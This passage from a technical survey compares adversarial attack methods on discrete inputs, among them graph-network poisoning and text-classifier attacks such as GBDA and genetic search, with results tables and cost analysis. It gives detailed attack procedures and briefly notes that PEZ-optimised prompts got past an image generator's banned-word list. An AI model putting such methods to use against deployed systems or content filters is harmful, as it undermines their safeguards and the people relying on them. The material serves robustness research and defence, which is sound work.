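The defense grew out of the observation that the attacks tend to add edges between nodes with little in common. Wu and colleagues took a node that the network misclassified with a confidence of 0.998 after Nettack's attack, and had the network learn a weight for each edge during training. The network gave low weights to most edges between dissimilar nodes, and classified the node correctly with a confidence of 0.912.

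They turned this into a filter. For each edge, the defender computes the Jaccard similarity of the two nodes, which is the number of properties that both have divided by the number that at least one has. Before training, the defender deletes every edge with a similarity of 0, such as a link between two papers whose abstracts share none of the recorded words. On clean graphs, the filter hardly affected accuracy, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. The filter needs informative node properties. PolBlogs has none, and the one-hot vectors that stand in for them never overlap, so the filter would delete every edge.

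| Share of 40 nodes still correct | Cora-ML | Cora-ML with defense | Citeseer | Citeseer with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 0.025 | 0.625 | 0.025 | 0.825 |
| JSMA | 0 | 0.775 | 0.05 | 0.775 |
| Nettack | 0.025 | 0.600 | 0.025 | 0.775 |
| IG-JSMA | 0 | 0.750 | 0.025 | 0.800 |

Without the defense, integrated gradients beat the one-step attack by one node on Cora-ML and tied it on Citeseer. JSMA with plain gradients also reached 0 on Cora-ML. But integrated gradients left the network more confident in its wrong answers, with an average classification margin of −0.897 on Cora-ML against −0.833 for the one-step attack.

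With the defense, the one-step attack did more damage than IG-JSMA on Cora-ML, reversing the order seen without it. The network classified 62.5% of the nodes correctly after the one-step attack and 75% after IG-JSMA. The difference is five nodes, so it could be chance. IG-JSMA may also have added more edges between nodes with nothing in common, which the filter deletes. None of the attacks accounted for the filter, and an attacker who knew about it could avoid these deletions by adding edges only between nodes that share at least one property.

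Wu and colleagues wrote in their preprint that, with integrated gradients, the discreteness problem "could easily be resolved". The published version, *Adversarial Examples for Graph Data* (2019), says only that the technique can handle the problem. Even this needs qualifying, because a path for a single edge resolves the problem but needs more computation than an exact check, while a shared path saves computation but doesn't give the effect of one flip. The experiments show that the attack works well on small graphs where simpler gradient attacks work almost as well. In *The problem of graph adversarial attacks*, a user of DeepRobust, a software library that includes the attack, reported less success, with a rate under 40% on Citeseer compared with over 90% for Nettack. Unsuitable settings may be to blame.

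### Paths for a few edges at a time

*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* follows the gradient along much shorter paths. Its attack, AtkSE, is a poisoning attack that takes its gradients from a surrogate model. Each flip takes these steps:

1. Train a surrogate on the current graph.
2. Compute the gradient for all node pairs five times, each time with a little random noise in the node properties, and take the average.
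3. Add 0.8 times the combined gradient from the previous flip (momentum).
4. Discard pairs whose slope has the wrong sign for the possible change, and keep the 64 with the steepest slopes.
5. For each of the 64, set the edge to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, average the slopes, and flip the edge with the best result.

The momentum reduces a different error from the one that paths correct. Training starts from random parameters, so two surrogates trained on the same graph have different gradients. Over the paper's 500 training runs, one edge had an average gradient of about 0.004 and another about 0.007, and flipping the second did more damage. But the two distributions overlap, so a single surrogate could easily rank the wrong edge first. With a momentum factor of 0.8, the surrogates' weights from newest to oldest are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, which add up to 5. After many flips, the newest surrogate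 contributes a fifth of the total weight in the shortlist, and the attacker gets this averaging without training any extra models.

The path step comes close to the exact effect on the surrogate's loss, with the surrogate's parameters held fixed. The paper plots the slope of this loss as each of four candidate edges goes from 0 to 1. All four curves are smooth. The starting slope overstates the average slope in three of them and understates it in the fourth.

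To save time, the attacker moves 16 edges at once. A path can compete with exact checks only in this way, because one backward pass gives a slope for each of the 16 edges, while a forward pass gives only one loss for all of them together. Four batches at five points each take 20 gradient passes (a forward and a backward pass each). A backward pass typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so this equals about 60 forward passes, compared with 64 for checking all 64 edges exactly. Batching therefore saves almost no time over exact checks, and it brings back some of the interaction error of a shared path. That error could be larger than the paper assumes, because the candidates are the pairs with the steepest slopes, which could well cluster around a few easily influenced nodes.

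The table gives the accuracy of two types of graph network, a graph convolutional network (GCN) and GraphSAGE, after an attack that flips 5% of the edges. The Metattack figures are for its strongest version.

| Dataset and target network | No attack | Metattack | AtkSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GraphSAGE | 80.8% | 74.9% | 73.3% |
| Cora, GCN | 81.7% | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| Cora-ML, GraphSAGE | 81.9% | 76.3% | 75.4% |
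| Cora-ML, GCN | 84.0% | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Citeseer, GraphSAGE | 69.8% | 60.8% | 60.7% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 69.9% | 60.4% | 59.5% |
| PolBlogs, GraphSAGE | 90.5% | 64.1% | 65.6% |
| PolBlogs, GCN | 95.4% | 75.8% | 71.5% |

AtkSE did more damage in seven of the eight cases. On average, Metattack lowered accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and AtkSE by another 1.3.

The paper removed one component of the attack at a time to find out which was responsible. Removing momentum raised the target networks' accuracy by an average of 0.93 points, compared with 0.84 for the paths and 0.50 for the noise averaging; higher accuracy means a weaker attack. Momentum was the most important component in four of the eight cases, and the paths were in three. The averages for momentum and the paths are too close to rank with confidence, because accuracy in a single case often varied by half a point or more between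 repetitions.

The version without paths also lacks the candidate selection, so the 0.84-point difference reflects both changes. A shortlist by itself shouldn't improve the choice, because the top edge in the full ranking is also the top edge in the shortlist. But the path step also rescores the candidates using only the newest surrogate, while the shortlist is based on several, and that could help even if the slopes were constant. The obvious comparison would keep the shortlist and measure the exact loss of all 64 edges, but the paper doesn't report it.

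### Paths between words

Another problem with the straight line in text is that it may pass through points far from any word's embedding, where training did not constrain the gradients.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes close to real words. Starting from a word, the algorithm searches the 500 nearest neighbors in the embedding space and selects one roughly in the direction of the baseline, here a padding token that fills empty positions. It then adjusts any coordinates that would move the wrong way and continues from the selected word. After 30 such points, it adds up the slopes, each multiplied by the length of its step. In one test of the language model DistilBERT on film-review sentences, the average distance from the path to the nearest word fell by about a third.

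Going from 10 points to 300 on the bent path increased the gap between the attributions' sum and the true total from 2.3% to 11.0%, while the same change on the straight line reduced it from 8.1% to 0.7%. Each extra point on the bent path is a detour to another word, which makes the path longer. Inserting points halfway between the existing ones does reduce the gap.

Sanyal and Ren tested the method as an explanation, not as an attack. In their main test, they replaced the 20% of words with the highest attributions with padding and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For DistilBERT on the same sentences, it fell to about 39% of its original value with the straight path and 28% with the bent one (geometric averages). They also asked people to rank explanations of 50 sentences from each of two datasets, and the bent path also did better in these rankings.

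The padding test resembles an attack that deletes words, but not one that substitutes them. An attacker considering replacing "good" with "bad" needs to know the effect of that swap, while a path to a padding token gives information about erasing "good". A path ending at "bad" would be more useful, but the attacker would then need a separate path for each of the thousands of possible replacements.

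The advantage of the bent path also depended on the baseline. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, repeated the comparison but used a mask token as the baseline, which models such as BERT learn to treat as a hidden word. The straight path then beat the bent one in all nine combinations of model and dataset, as measured by the fall in the predicted class's probability. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) proposed another bent path, also for explaining models, with evenly spaced points that move to nearby words.

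Enguehard's own method moves one word to the mask token and keeps the rest of the text fixed. It beat the ordinary shared path in eight of the nine combinations. This is interesting for attackers because the test masks several words at once, which should favor a path that moves them together. At least in these models, measuring each word's effect separately seems to predict the effect of a small group of changes better than following a path that erases the entire text.

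By completeness, however, the total for each word approaches the change in output from masking that word. Masking each word separately should therefore give nearly the same ranking. For a sentence of 25 words, masking takes 26 forward passes, while Enguehard's method with 50 points takes 1,250 gradient passes. Enguehard's method ran for about five days with BERT on 2,000 long film reviews. Enguehard compares the method with other gradient-based explanations but not with direct masking.

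### Computation and recent attacks

The methods differ greatly in the computation they need and in what they provide for it:

| Method | What moves along the path | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| One-step estimate | Nothing | 1 gradient pass for all flips |
| Integrated gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues) | All features | 20 to 300 gradient passes for all features |
| IG-JSMA (Wu and colleagues) | All edges, apparently | 20 gradient passes for removals in the illustration; additions need a second path |
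| AtkSE | 16 edges | 25 gradient passes per flip, plus training a surrogate |
| Bent path (Sanyal and Ren) | All words | 30 gradient passes, plus a search for the path |
| One-word path (Enguehard) | One word | 50 gradient passes per word |
| Exact effect | Nothing | 1 forward pass per flip |

Wu and colleagues increase the number of steps for nodes with a low classification margin until the results stabilize, so the number can exceed 20. A path to the all-one matrix also requires holding the full adjacency matrix in memory. For a graph with 100,000 nodes, that matrix has 10 billion entries and takes up about 40 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

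Path methods remain popular for other purposes. *EAP-GP* (2025) uses them to get around saturation when tracing which connections inside a language model produce a behavior. Huang and Kong's *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (2022) uses them to create adversarial images that also fool other networks, and *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* (2024) argues that such attacks need different paths from those that suit explanations. *IWA* (2021), by Wang, Liu and colleagues, also attacks network-traffic records, but it treats the inputs as continuous values between 0 and 1.

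Attacks on discrete inputs seem to have made little use of paths in 2025 and 2026. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) replaces single tokens to change a language model's internal features, and chooses the replacements much as GCG does. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* predicts gradients to avoid the backward pass, which lets its version of GCG process changes 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Using a path would instead multiply the number of backward passes.

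For graphs, *EvA* doesn't use gradients, partly because they don't capture interactions between edges. Integrating gradients along a path for a single edge wouldn't capture them either, because it gives the effect of flipping that edge with all other edges unchanged.

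## Optimising a continuous version of the input

Path methods measure slopes between valid inputs, but the attack still flips from one valid input to another. In a continuous relaxation, the attacker moves the input through the space between valid inputs in many small gradient steps, and converts the result to allowed values only at the end. Al-Dujaili and colleagues did this conversion by rounding malware features.

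Each step is short, which largely removes the error of applying a linear estimate over a large change in the input. However, the best relaxed input may not be near any good valid input, so converting it to a valid one can introduce a new error. The rounding gap is the difference between the loss at the relaxed optimum and the loss after conversion.

### A two-category example

Suppose a feature has two categories, a and b, with one-dimensional embeddings of −1 and +1. The feature is now a. The attacker gives b a share p, which puts the embedding at e = 2p − 1, and wants to maximise

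J(p) = 0.2 + 0.1p + 4p(1 − p)

The last term equals 1 − e², so it peaks at an embedding of 0, which belongs to neither category.

| Input | p | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Category a | 0 | 0.20 |
| Relaxed optimum | 0.5125 | 1.25 |
| Category b | 1 | 0.30 |

If each step is 0.1 times the slope, p goes from 0 to 0.41, 0.49 and 0.51, and settles at 0.5125. This value maximises the relaxed loss, but rounding to b reduces the loss from 1.25 to 0.30. The exact effect of the flip is a gain of 0.1, compared with a gain of 1.05 at the relaxed optimum and a one-step estimate of 4.1.

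Language models have the same problem. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work on soft prompts, which are sequences of freely chosen embeddings placed before a text. In that work, moving each embedding of a well-trained soft prompt to the nearest token's embedding badly damaged the prompt's performance.

The attacker can avoid the gap in this example by treating p as a probability and maximising the expected loss over valid inputs, 0.2(1 − p) + 0.3p. This is linear in p and highest at p = 1, which is category b. With several independent features, the expected loss is linear in each feature's probabilities. The attacker can therefore fix the features one at a time, each at its best category, without lowering the expected loss. The result is a valid input whose loss is at least as high as the maximum expected loss.

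Computing the expected loss exactly would require running the model on every combination of categories, so practical attacks approximate it, often by feeding the model blends of categories. When the number of flips is limited, the valid input reached in this way may also exceed that limit.

### A distribution over words

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA, an attack that searches for a probability distribution over texts. GBDA keeps a score for every vocabulary token at every position, which is 975,000 scores for a text of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,500. A softmax turns the scores at each position into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The original token starts with a score of 12 or 15 and all others with 0, which gives the original a probability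 of 83% or 99% with this vocabulary.

Drawing a token at random blocks the gradient, because a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the draw unchanged. The Gumbel-softmax trick, whose noise also gives its name to the learned Gumbel Attack of Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, replaces the draw with a smooth calculation:

1. Add random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each score. Picking the token with the highest noisy score would select every token with exactly its softmax probability.
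2. Instead of picking one, divide the noisy scores by a temperature T and apply a softmax, which gives a blend of tokens.
3. Feed the blend's embedding to the model, compute the loss and backpropagate to the scores.

Suppose only two tokens matter and their noisy scores differ by 1. The leading token gets 73% of the blend at T = 1 and 99.995% at T = 0.1. A low temperature therefore keeps the blends close to real tokens, but it also reduces the slope of the leading token's share with respect to its score, in this case from 0.2 to 0.0005.

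GBDA minimises

expected margin loss + λ₁ · (unlikelihood of the text) + λ₂ · (1 − similarity to the original)

The margin loss is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, plus a constant κ, with a minimum of 0. Once the highest other logit exceeds the correct class's by κ, the loss is 0 and no longer affects the optimisation. The second term is a language model's negative log-likelihood for the text, and the third compares the words' vectors in context with those of the original. GBDA does not limit the number of flips, so only these two penalties keep the text close to the original.

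After 100 gradient steps, the attacker draws up to 100 texts from the distribution and stops at the first one that fools the model. Guo and colleagues test the draws this way because, they warn, some can fail even after the optimisation has succeeded, which is another instance of the rounding gap.

Even a sequence of real tokens may not be a valid input. If the attack chooses "jui" followed by "cy", the text is "juicy", which the model's tokenizer may split into "juic" and "y" instead. This affected about 2% of tokens, and the reported accuracies account for it.

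On a set of news items, GBDA cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. BERT-Attack, an earlier attack that needs only the model's output scores, cut it to 10.6%. Because GBDA used BERT's gradients, Guo and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they optimised the distribution on GPT-2 and tried up to 1,000 samples from it on BERT. Accuracy fell to 8.8% with 107 queries per text, compared with 213 for BERT-Attack. Accuracy was also lower under GBDA on the other tasks, although GBDA needed more queries than BERT-Attack when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. None of the baselines used gradients, so these results don't show whether a relaxation beats an attack like HotFlip.

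The penalties don't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. In one published example, the first sentence says that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits where these exist, and the second says that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum level. The model correctly classifies the pair as a contradiction. After GBDA changes "no" to "varying", the model classifies the second sentence as following from the first, which is arguably right.

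### Edge weights and projection

An edge has only two states, so a single number can describe its relaxation. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, give each pair of nodes a flip weight s between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.3 raises an absent edge from 0 to 0.3 and lowers an existing one from 1 to 0.7. The attacker's problem becomes

maximise J(s) subject to 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 for each pair and Σs ≤ k

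where k is the budget. Their method is projected gradient descent (PGD). After each gradient step, the attacker moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies the limits. If clipping the weights to the range from 0 to 1 leaves their sum above k, the attacker first subtracts the same number μ from all of them, choosing μ so that the clipped weights sum to exactly k. A bisection search finds μ quickly.

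For example, with a budget of 1, a gradient step might give weights of 1.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Subtracting μ = 0.4 from each and clipping gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which sum to 1.

To obtain a valid graph, the attacker makes each flip at random, with probability equal to its weight. In the example, this produces no flips 21% of the time, one flip 58% of the time and two flips 21% of the time, so the budget holds only on average. Xu and colleagues draw 20 graphs, discard those over the budget and keep the one that causes the most errors.

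The table gives error rates with a budget of 5% of the edges and the network's parameters held fixed. Greedy search here means Metattack without retraining.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| Metattack, strongest version | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Greedy search | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD, margin loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

Greedy search is the fairest baseline for PGD, since Metattack is designed for a network that will be retrained. PGD added 9.8 percentage points to the error on Cora, compared with 7.0 for greedy search. Xu and colleagues also tested a version that updates the network's parameters during the attack. Against a retrained network, this version caused a higher error rate than Metattack on Cora (30.8% compared with 29.6%) but a slightly lower one on Citeseer (39.6% compared with 39.7%).

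PGD needs a weight for every pair of nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, report that such an attack takes around 20 gigabytes of memory on PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes. Their version, PR-BCD, optimises only a random block of pairs at a time:

1. Draw a block of pairs and set their weights to 0.
2. Take a gradient step on these weights and project them onto the budget.
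3. Keep the pairs with positive weights and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half of the weights are positive, drop the smallest so that half of the block is new.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the remaining weights.
5. Test the graph that flips the k pairs with the largest weights, then random draws, and keep the best graph within the budget.

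The first candidate in step 5 always meets the budget, so the attack is guaranteed to end with a valid graph. Geisler and colleagues advise users to monitor the relaxation error, their term for the rounding gap.

On Cora-ML with a budget of 10% of the edges, PR-BCD lowered a graph convolutional network's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, and ordinary PGD lowered it to 66.2%, so optimising only blocks of node pairs did not weaken the attack here. But a greedy gradient attack lowered accuracy to 64.1%, and a greedy version that also works in blocks lowered it to 62.2%, so the relaxed attacks did not show the advantage over greedy ones that Xu and colleagues found. The relaxed attacks did better when Geisler and colleagues tested the same altered graphs on eight other models, five of which lost more accuracy to PGD than to the greedy attack.

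The choice of loss explains much of the change. Cross-entropy keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so an attack on a whole graph can use its budget on nodes that are already misclassified. The greedy attack lowered accuracy only to 73.6% with cross-entropy, but to 64.1% with a loss that counts only the nodes the model still classifies correctly.

That second loss hardly helps PGD. Once a node is misclassified, its edges no longer receive a gradient, but the projection still subtracts μ from their weights. The weights shrink until the model classifies the node correctly again, and the cycle repeats. Geisler and colleagues therefore use a smooth loss for PGD that still rewards pushing a node somewhat past the decision boundary.

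PR-BCD made it possible to attack much larger graphs. For Products, a network of 2.4 million nodes, a full adjacency matrix would take 24 terabytes. Changing about 2% of the network's edges pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the accuracy of a model that uses no edges. *Poisoning × Evasion*, a 2023 paper on combining the two kinds of attack, builds on PR-BCD. *Everything Perturbed All at Once* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses another relaxation to avoid the repeated retraining that makes Metattack slow.

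### Gradients taken at real tokens

Wen and colleagues designed their method, PEZ, to find prompts made of real tokens. It keeps a continuous embedding for each position but never evaluates the model there. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the real token nearest to each continuous embedding.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient at these real tokens.
3. Apply the gradient to the continuous embeddings.

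When the optimisation ends, the nearest tokens form the prompt. The attacker fixes the number of positions in advance and can exclude tokens by leaving them out of the nearest-token search.

PEZ keeps the continuous embeddings from one step to the next, so small steps add up. Suppose two tokens have embeddings of 0 and 1, and each gradient step moves the embedding up by 0.1. A method that returns to the nearest token after every step goes from 0 to 0.1 and back to 0 each time, so it never reaches the second token. PEZ switches to the second token once the continuous embedding passes 0.5.

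In the two-category example, the slope is 4.1 at a and −3.9 at b. With steps of 0.1 times the slope, PEZ moves p from 0 to 0.41 and then to 0.82, where b becomes the nearest category. The next step moves p back to 0.43, where a is nearest again. Because p never settles, the last round may return either category. But PEZ computes every loss on a valid input, so an attacker who keeps the input with the best loss will choose b. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), which compares PEZ with other discrete optimisers, also returns the best-scoring prompt.

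The main test was finding a text prompt that describes a given image. PEZ maximised the similarity between prompt and image as measured by CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as comparable vectors. An image generator then produced a new picture from the prompt, and a larger CLIP model was used to score its similarity to the original. The baseline, CLIP Interrogator, combines an automatic caption with phrases from a large collection.

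| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

PEZ used a tenth as many tokens as the baseline, nearly matched it on two image sets, and beat it on Celeb-A, a set of portraits. The soft prompt's low scores show that an embedding tuned to one model's loss can fail when another model uses it, even though the image generator and CLIP shared a text encoder. These scores don't measure the rounding gap, because Wen and colleagues didn't convert the soft prompt to tokens.

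Restricting prompts to real tokens lowered accuracy in a test on film reviews by Wen and colleagues. On the model used to optimise the prompts, a soft prompt reached 93.4% accuracy and PEZ 88.1%. FluentPrompt, which returns to real tokens after every step, reached 88.3%, so PEZ's memory for small steps did not improve accuracy there. When the prompts were moved to a larger model, OPT-6.7B, PEZ did better than FluentPrompt, with 72.4% compared with 61.7%. Wen and colleagues also used PEZ as an attack to get past an image generator's list of banned words.

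### Categorical features

Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, apply the Gumbel-softmax trick to any input made of categories. Their attack, PCAA, gives each feature a probability for every category and aims to

maximise the expected loss, subject to a low probability of exceeding the budget

The number of changed features has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces the limit on that number with a penalty. The penalty applies when Σ −ln πᵢ exceeds a threshold ζ, where πᵢ is the probability that feature i keeps its original category.

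This sum only roughly approximates the number of flips. A feature that keeps its category with probability 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum, close to its expected 0.1 flips. A feature that is almost certain to change, with πᵢ = 0.01, adds 4.6 for about one flip. For the same 4.6, the attack could give 44 features a 10% chance of changing, or 4.4 expected flips. To compensate, Xu, He and colleagues run the attack with several values of ζ and draw 100 inputs for each. They count the attack as successful if at least one input fools the model within the true budget.

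The table compares PCAA with searches that first select the most influential features and then look for the best changes to them. The exhaustive search tries every combination of changes to the selected features, while the greedy searches add changes one at a time. The table gives success rates, with the average running time in brackets. IPS is a set of intrusion-detection records whose features have 1,103 possible values.

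| Data and budget | Exhaustive | Greedy | Greedy, features chosen by gradient | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS, 2 flips | 81.2% (2,028 s) | 71.3% (38 s) | 63.7% (2 s) | 80.5% (14 s) |
| IPS, 5 flips | over 10 hours | 91.2% (43 s) | 82.4% (5 s) | 96.6% (15 s) |
| News, 4 flips | 83.1% (19,160 s) | 74.5% (16 s) | 67.5% (0.6 s) | 84.7% (18 s) |
| DNA, 5 flips | 92.6% (8 s) | 83.7% (0.9 s) | 80.5% (0.04 s) | 92.9% (3 s) |

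PCAA comes close to the exhaustive search or beats it, and its running time hardly changes with the budget. But the fastest greedy search is about 80 times faster than PCAA on DNA, and Xu, He and colleagues don't report how well that search would do if it ran for as long as PCAA.

The exhaustive search also seems weaker than its name suggests. With a budget of one flip on the news data, it succeeded on 41.2% of texts, while PCAA succeeded on 46.3%. A search that checked whether every allowed flip succeeded would do at least as well as PCAA, so this one must miss some successful flips.

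Speed matters most in adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples throughout. Xu, He and colleagues argue that PCAA suits this because its gradient steps can run on a whole batch of examples at once, while the search attacks handle one example at a time. PCAA has this advantage over the searches they tested, but not over one-step attacks, which can also run in batches.

On film reviews, raising ζ during training from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the success rate of a genetic attack on an LSTM from 37.5% to 26.3%, but raised the error on unaltered reviews from 16.1% to 18.4%. The genetic attack doesn't use gradients, so gradient obfuscation can't explain the improvement.

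### Making a graph transformer differentiable

A relaxation works only if the model accepts in-between inputs and its output changes smoothly with them. Graph convolutional networks meet this condition because they multiply by the adjacency matrix. Graph transformers use attention, a weighted average with learned weights, to let every node draw on every other node, and they add positional encodings, numbers that describe each node's place in the graph. They often fail the condition because many of these encodings come from whole-number counts or table lookups.

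*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch et al., 2025) introduces continuous replacements for five such models. Each replacement must give the same output as the original for every valid graph, be continuous and almost everywhere differentiable between valid graphs, and add little computation.

| Component | Obstacle | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges at a node | The model looks up a vector for each whole number | 3.4 edges give 60% of the vector for 3 and 40% of the vector for 4 |
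| Shortest path between nodes | The model counts whole steps | An edge of weight w has length 1/w, and the model interpolates between whole distances |
| Attention limited to neighbors | A node is either a neighbor or not | Each neighbor's share of attention is scaled by the edge's weight |
| Eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, used as coordinates | Their signs are arbitrary, and their slopes are unstable when eigenvalues are close | A first-order estimate of how they change |

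These requirements don't remove the rounding gap, since many functions agree on valid graphs and differ in between, just as x and x² agree at 0 and 1 but differ between them. The replacements can also bring back older problems. If two nodes are three steps apart, a new direct edge shortens their distance only once its weight exceeds 1/3. Below that weight, the slope of their distance is zero, so the attack has to get its gradient from other parts of the model. The replacement for eigenvectors is a one-step estimate, so it is generally inexact after real flips.

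Foth and colleagues combined the replacements with PR-BCD, ran 125 steps and kept the strongest of 20 sampled graphs. In the most realistic test, the models had to detect fake news from the pattern of retweets, and the attack added real users from other retweet networks. In some cases, changes amounting to 2% of the edges halved a model's accuracy. On celebrity news, with a budget of 10%, the attack lowered the accuracy of Graphormer, one of the five models, from 98% to 38%. A random baseline lowered it only to 61.5%.

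Another model, SAN, which uses Laplacian eigenvectors, looked surprisingly robust, but the evidence is weak because the gradient attacks did no better than random changes. On the same task, the gradient attacks left its accuracy between 89.5% and 94%, depending on which replacements they used, while random changes brought it down to 87.5%. The test had only 50 graphs, so small differences mean little. On a set of discussion threads, graphs made to fool a graph convolutional network also did more damage to SAN than the attack designed for it. Foth and colleagues suggest that errors in the eigenvector estimate may have added noise to the gradients.

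For Graphormer, each replacement alone gave a stronger attack than the random baseline, but adding the others sometimes weakened it. Foth and colleagues recommend trying the replacements separately.

Graphormer had been one of the most fragile models, but adversarial training with these attacks made it far more robust than a graph convolutional network trained in the same way. But the speed advantage of PCAA didn't carry over. The attack had to process the graphs in a batch one by one and recompute the positional encodings after every change. Training therefore took at least 2B times as many model runs as usual, where B is the number of graphs in a batch.

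## Searching with exact evaluations

Running the model on each candidate flip avoids both the estimation error and the rounding gap. Even a 30-token text has 975,000 possible single flips, though, so it is difficult to choose which ones to test. Some searches select candidates without a gradient, while others first use one to narrow the list.

### Greedy, beam and genetic search

Suppose an input has n positions, each with V allowed replacements. Greedy search tests all n·V single flips, makes the best one and starts again from the new input. If each position may change only once, k flips take

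V · (n + (n − 1) + … + (n − k + 1))

model runs, slightly fewer than k·n·V. Attackers usually keep V small by allowing only a few synonyms per word. With 30 words and 15 synonyms for each, five flips take 2,100 runs.

Beam search, which HotFlip runs on summed estimates, can also use exact scores. With a beam of b inputs, every round after the first takes up to b times as many runs as greedy search, but the extra runs can find flips that only work together. In the earlier example, f = 0.1x₃ + x₁x₂, greedy search gained only 0.1. A beam of two also keeps one of the flips that seem useless, say x₁, and finds in the next round that adding x₂ raises f to 1. If hundreds of useless flips were tied at 0, however, a beam this narrow would probably keep the wrong one.

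The search takes far fewer runs if the attacker ranks the positions first. The attacker deletes each word in turn to see how much it matters, which takes n runs, and then tries replacements only at the most important positions.

Genetic search keeps a whole population of altered inputs and combines them. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, use a population of 60 texts and at most 20 generations:

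1. Make 60 altered copies of the text. For each copy, pick a word at random, find up to four synonyms that fit the context, run the model on each and keep the best.
2. Stop if the best text in the population fools the model. Otherwise, carry it over unchanged.
3. Create 59 new texts. For each, draw two parents, favoring those closest to success, and take every word at random from one parent or the other.
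4. Change one more word in each new text as in step 1, and return to step 2.

If one parent has flipped x₁ and the other x₂, their child has a one in four chance of inheriting both flips.

The table compares the number of runs. The example has 30 words, 15 synonyms per word and a budget of five flips. The last column gives the averages that *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) reports for attacks on a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews.

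| Search | Model runs | Example | Average on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | about k·n·V | 2,100 | 810 |
| Beam of 8 | up to about 8·k·n·V | 13,650 | 5,546 |
| Ranked positions | n + k·V | 105 | 189 |
| Genetic, 60 texts, 20 generations | up to about 60·20·V | 18,000 | 5,098 |

The number of runs in greedy and beam search grows roughly with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more positions to test and usually needs more flips. In a genetic search, the number of runs doesn't depend directly on length.

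Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic search to change the predicted sentiment of 97% of film reviews while replacing at most 20% of the words. The attack also succeeded on 70% of examples in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. A baseline that repeatedly applied the same random-position replacement to a single copy succeeded on only 52% of the reviews. But for a 100-word review, the baseline takes about 80 model runs (20 replacements with four synonyms each), while the genetic search can use nearly 5,000. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from combining texts and how much from testing more of them. Yoo and colleagues found that genetic search often did no better than a greedy search that tests every position.

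Researchers still search with exact evaluations. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes a genetic attack that needs only the model's logit and uses word embeddings to find replacement words.

### Greedy Attack and its learned version

In Yang and colleagues' Greedy Attack, the attacker replaces each of the d words in turn with padding and selects the k words that matter most. At each selected position, the attacker tries every word in a fixed dictionary and keeps the best. This takes d + k·|W′| runs of the model, where |W′| is the size of the dictionary.

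For film reviews, which averaged 326 words, the dictionary held the 500 most frequent words. Two flips therefore take about 1,326 runs, compared with about 325,500 for a full greedy search over the same dictionary. The saving depends on the assumption that words with little effect when erased also have little effect when replaced, which can be false. Erasing a neutral word may have no effect, but replacing it with "awful" could change the prediction, and Greedy Attack would not test that flip.

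Even so, it was the most effective attack Yang and colleagues tested on three text classifiers. Changing five characters reduced a character-level news classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing.

Gumbel Attack replaces most of these runs with training. One network learns to select positions, and a second learns to select words for those positions. The Gumbel-softmax trick, which GBDA also uses, turns their choices into blends before they reach the target model, so the target's gradient can train both networks. After training, the attacker passes a new text through the two networks and makes the flips they rank highest, without running the target. An attacker who can't obtain gradients can train the networks on exact scores instead.

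For the film reviews, training both networks on 25,000 reviews twice takes roughly 100,000 gradient passes through the target, or four per review if 25,000 reviews are then attacked. The second network also had to be trained first on exact scores for 1,000 reviews, because the Gumbel objective alone was too noisy. With two positions per review and 500 words per position, this would add a million runs, or 40 per attacked review. The total per review is still far below 1,326, but an attacker with only ten reviews would need less computation with Greedy Attack.

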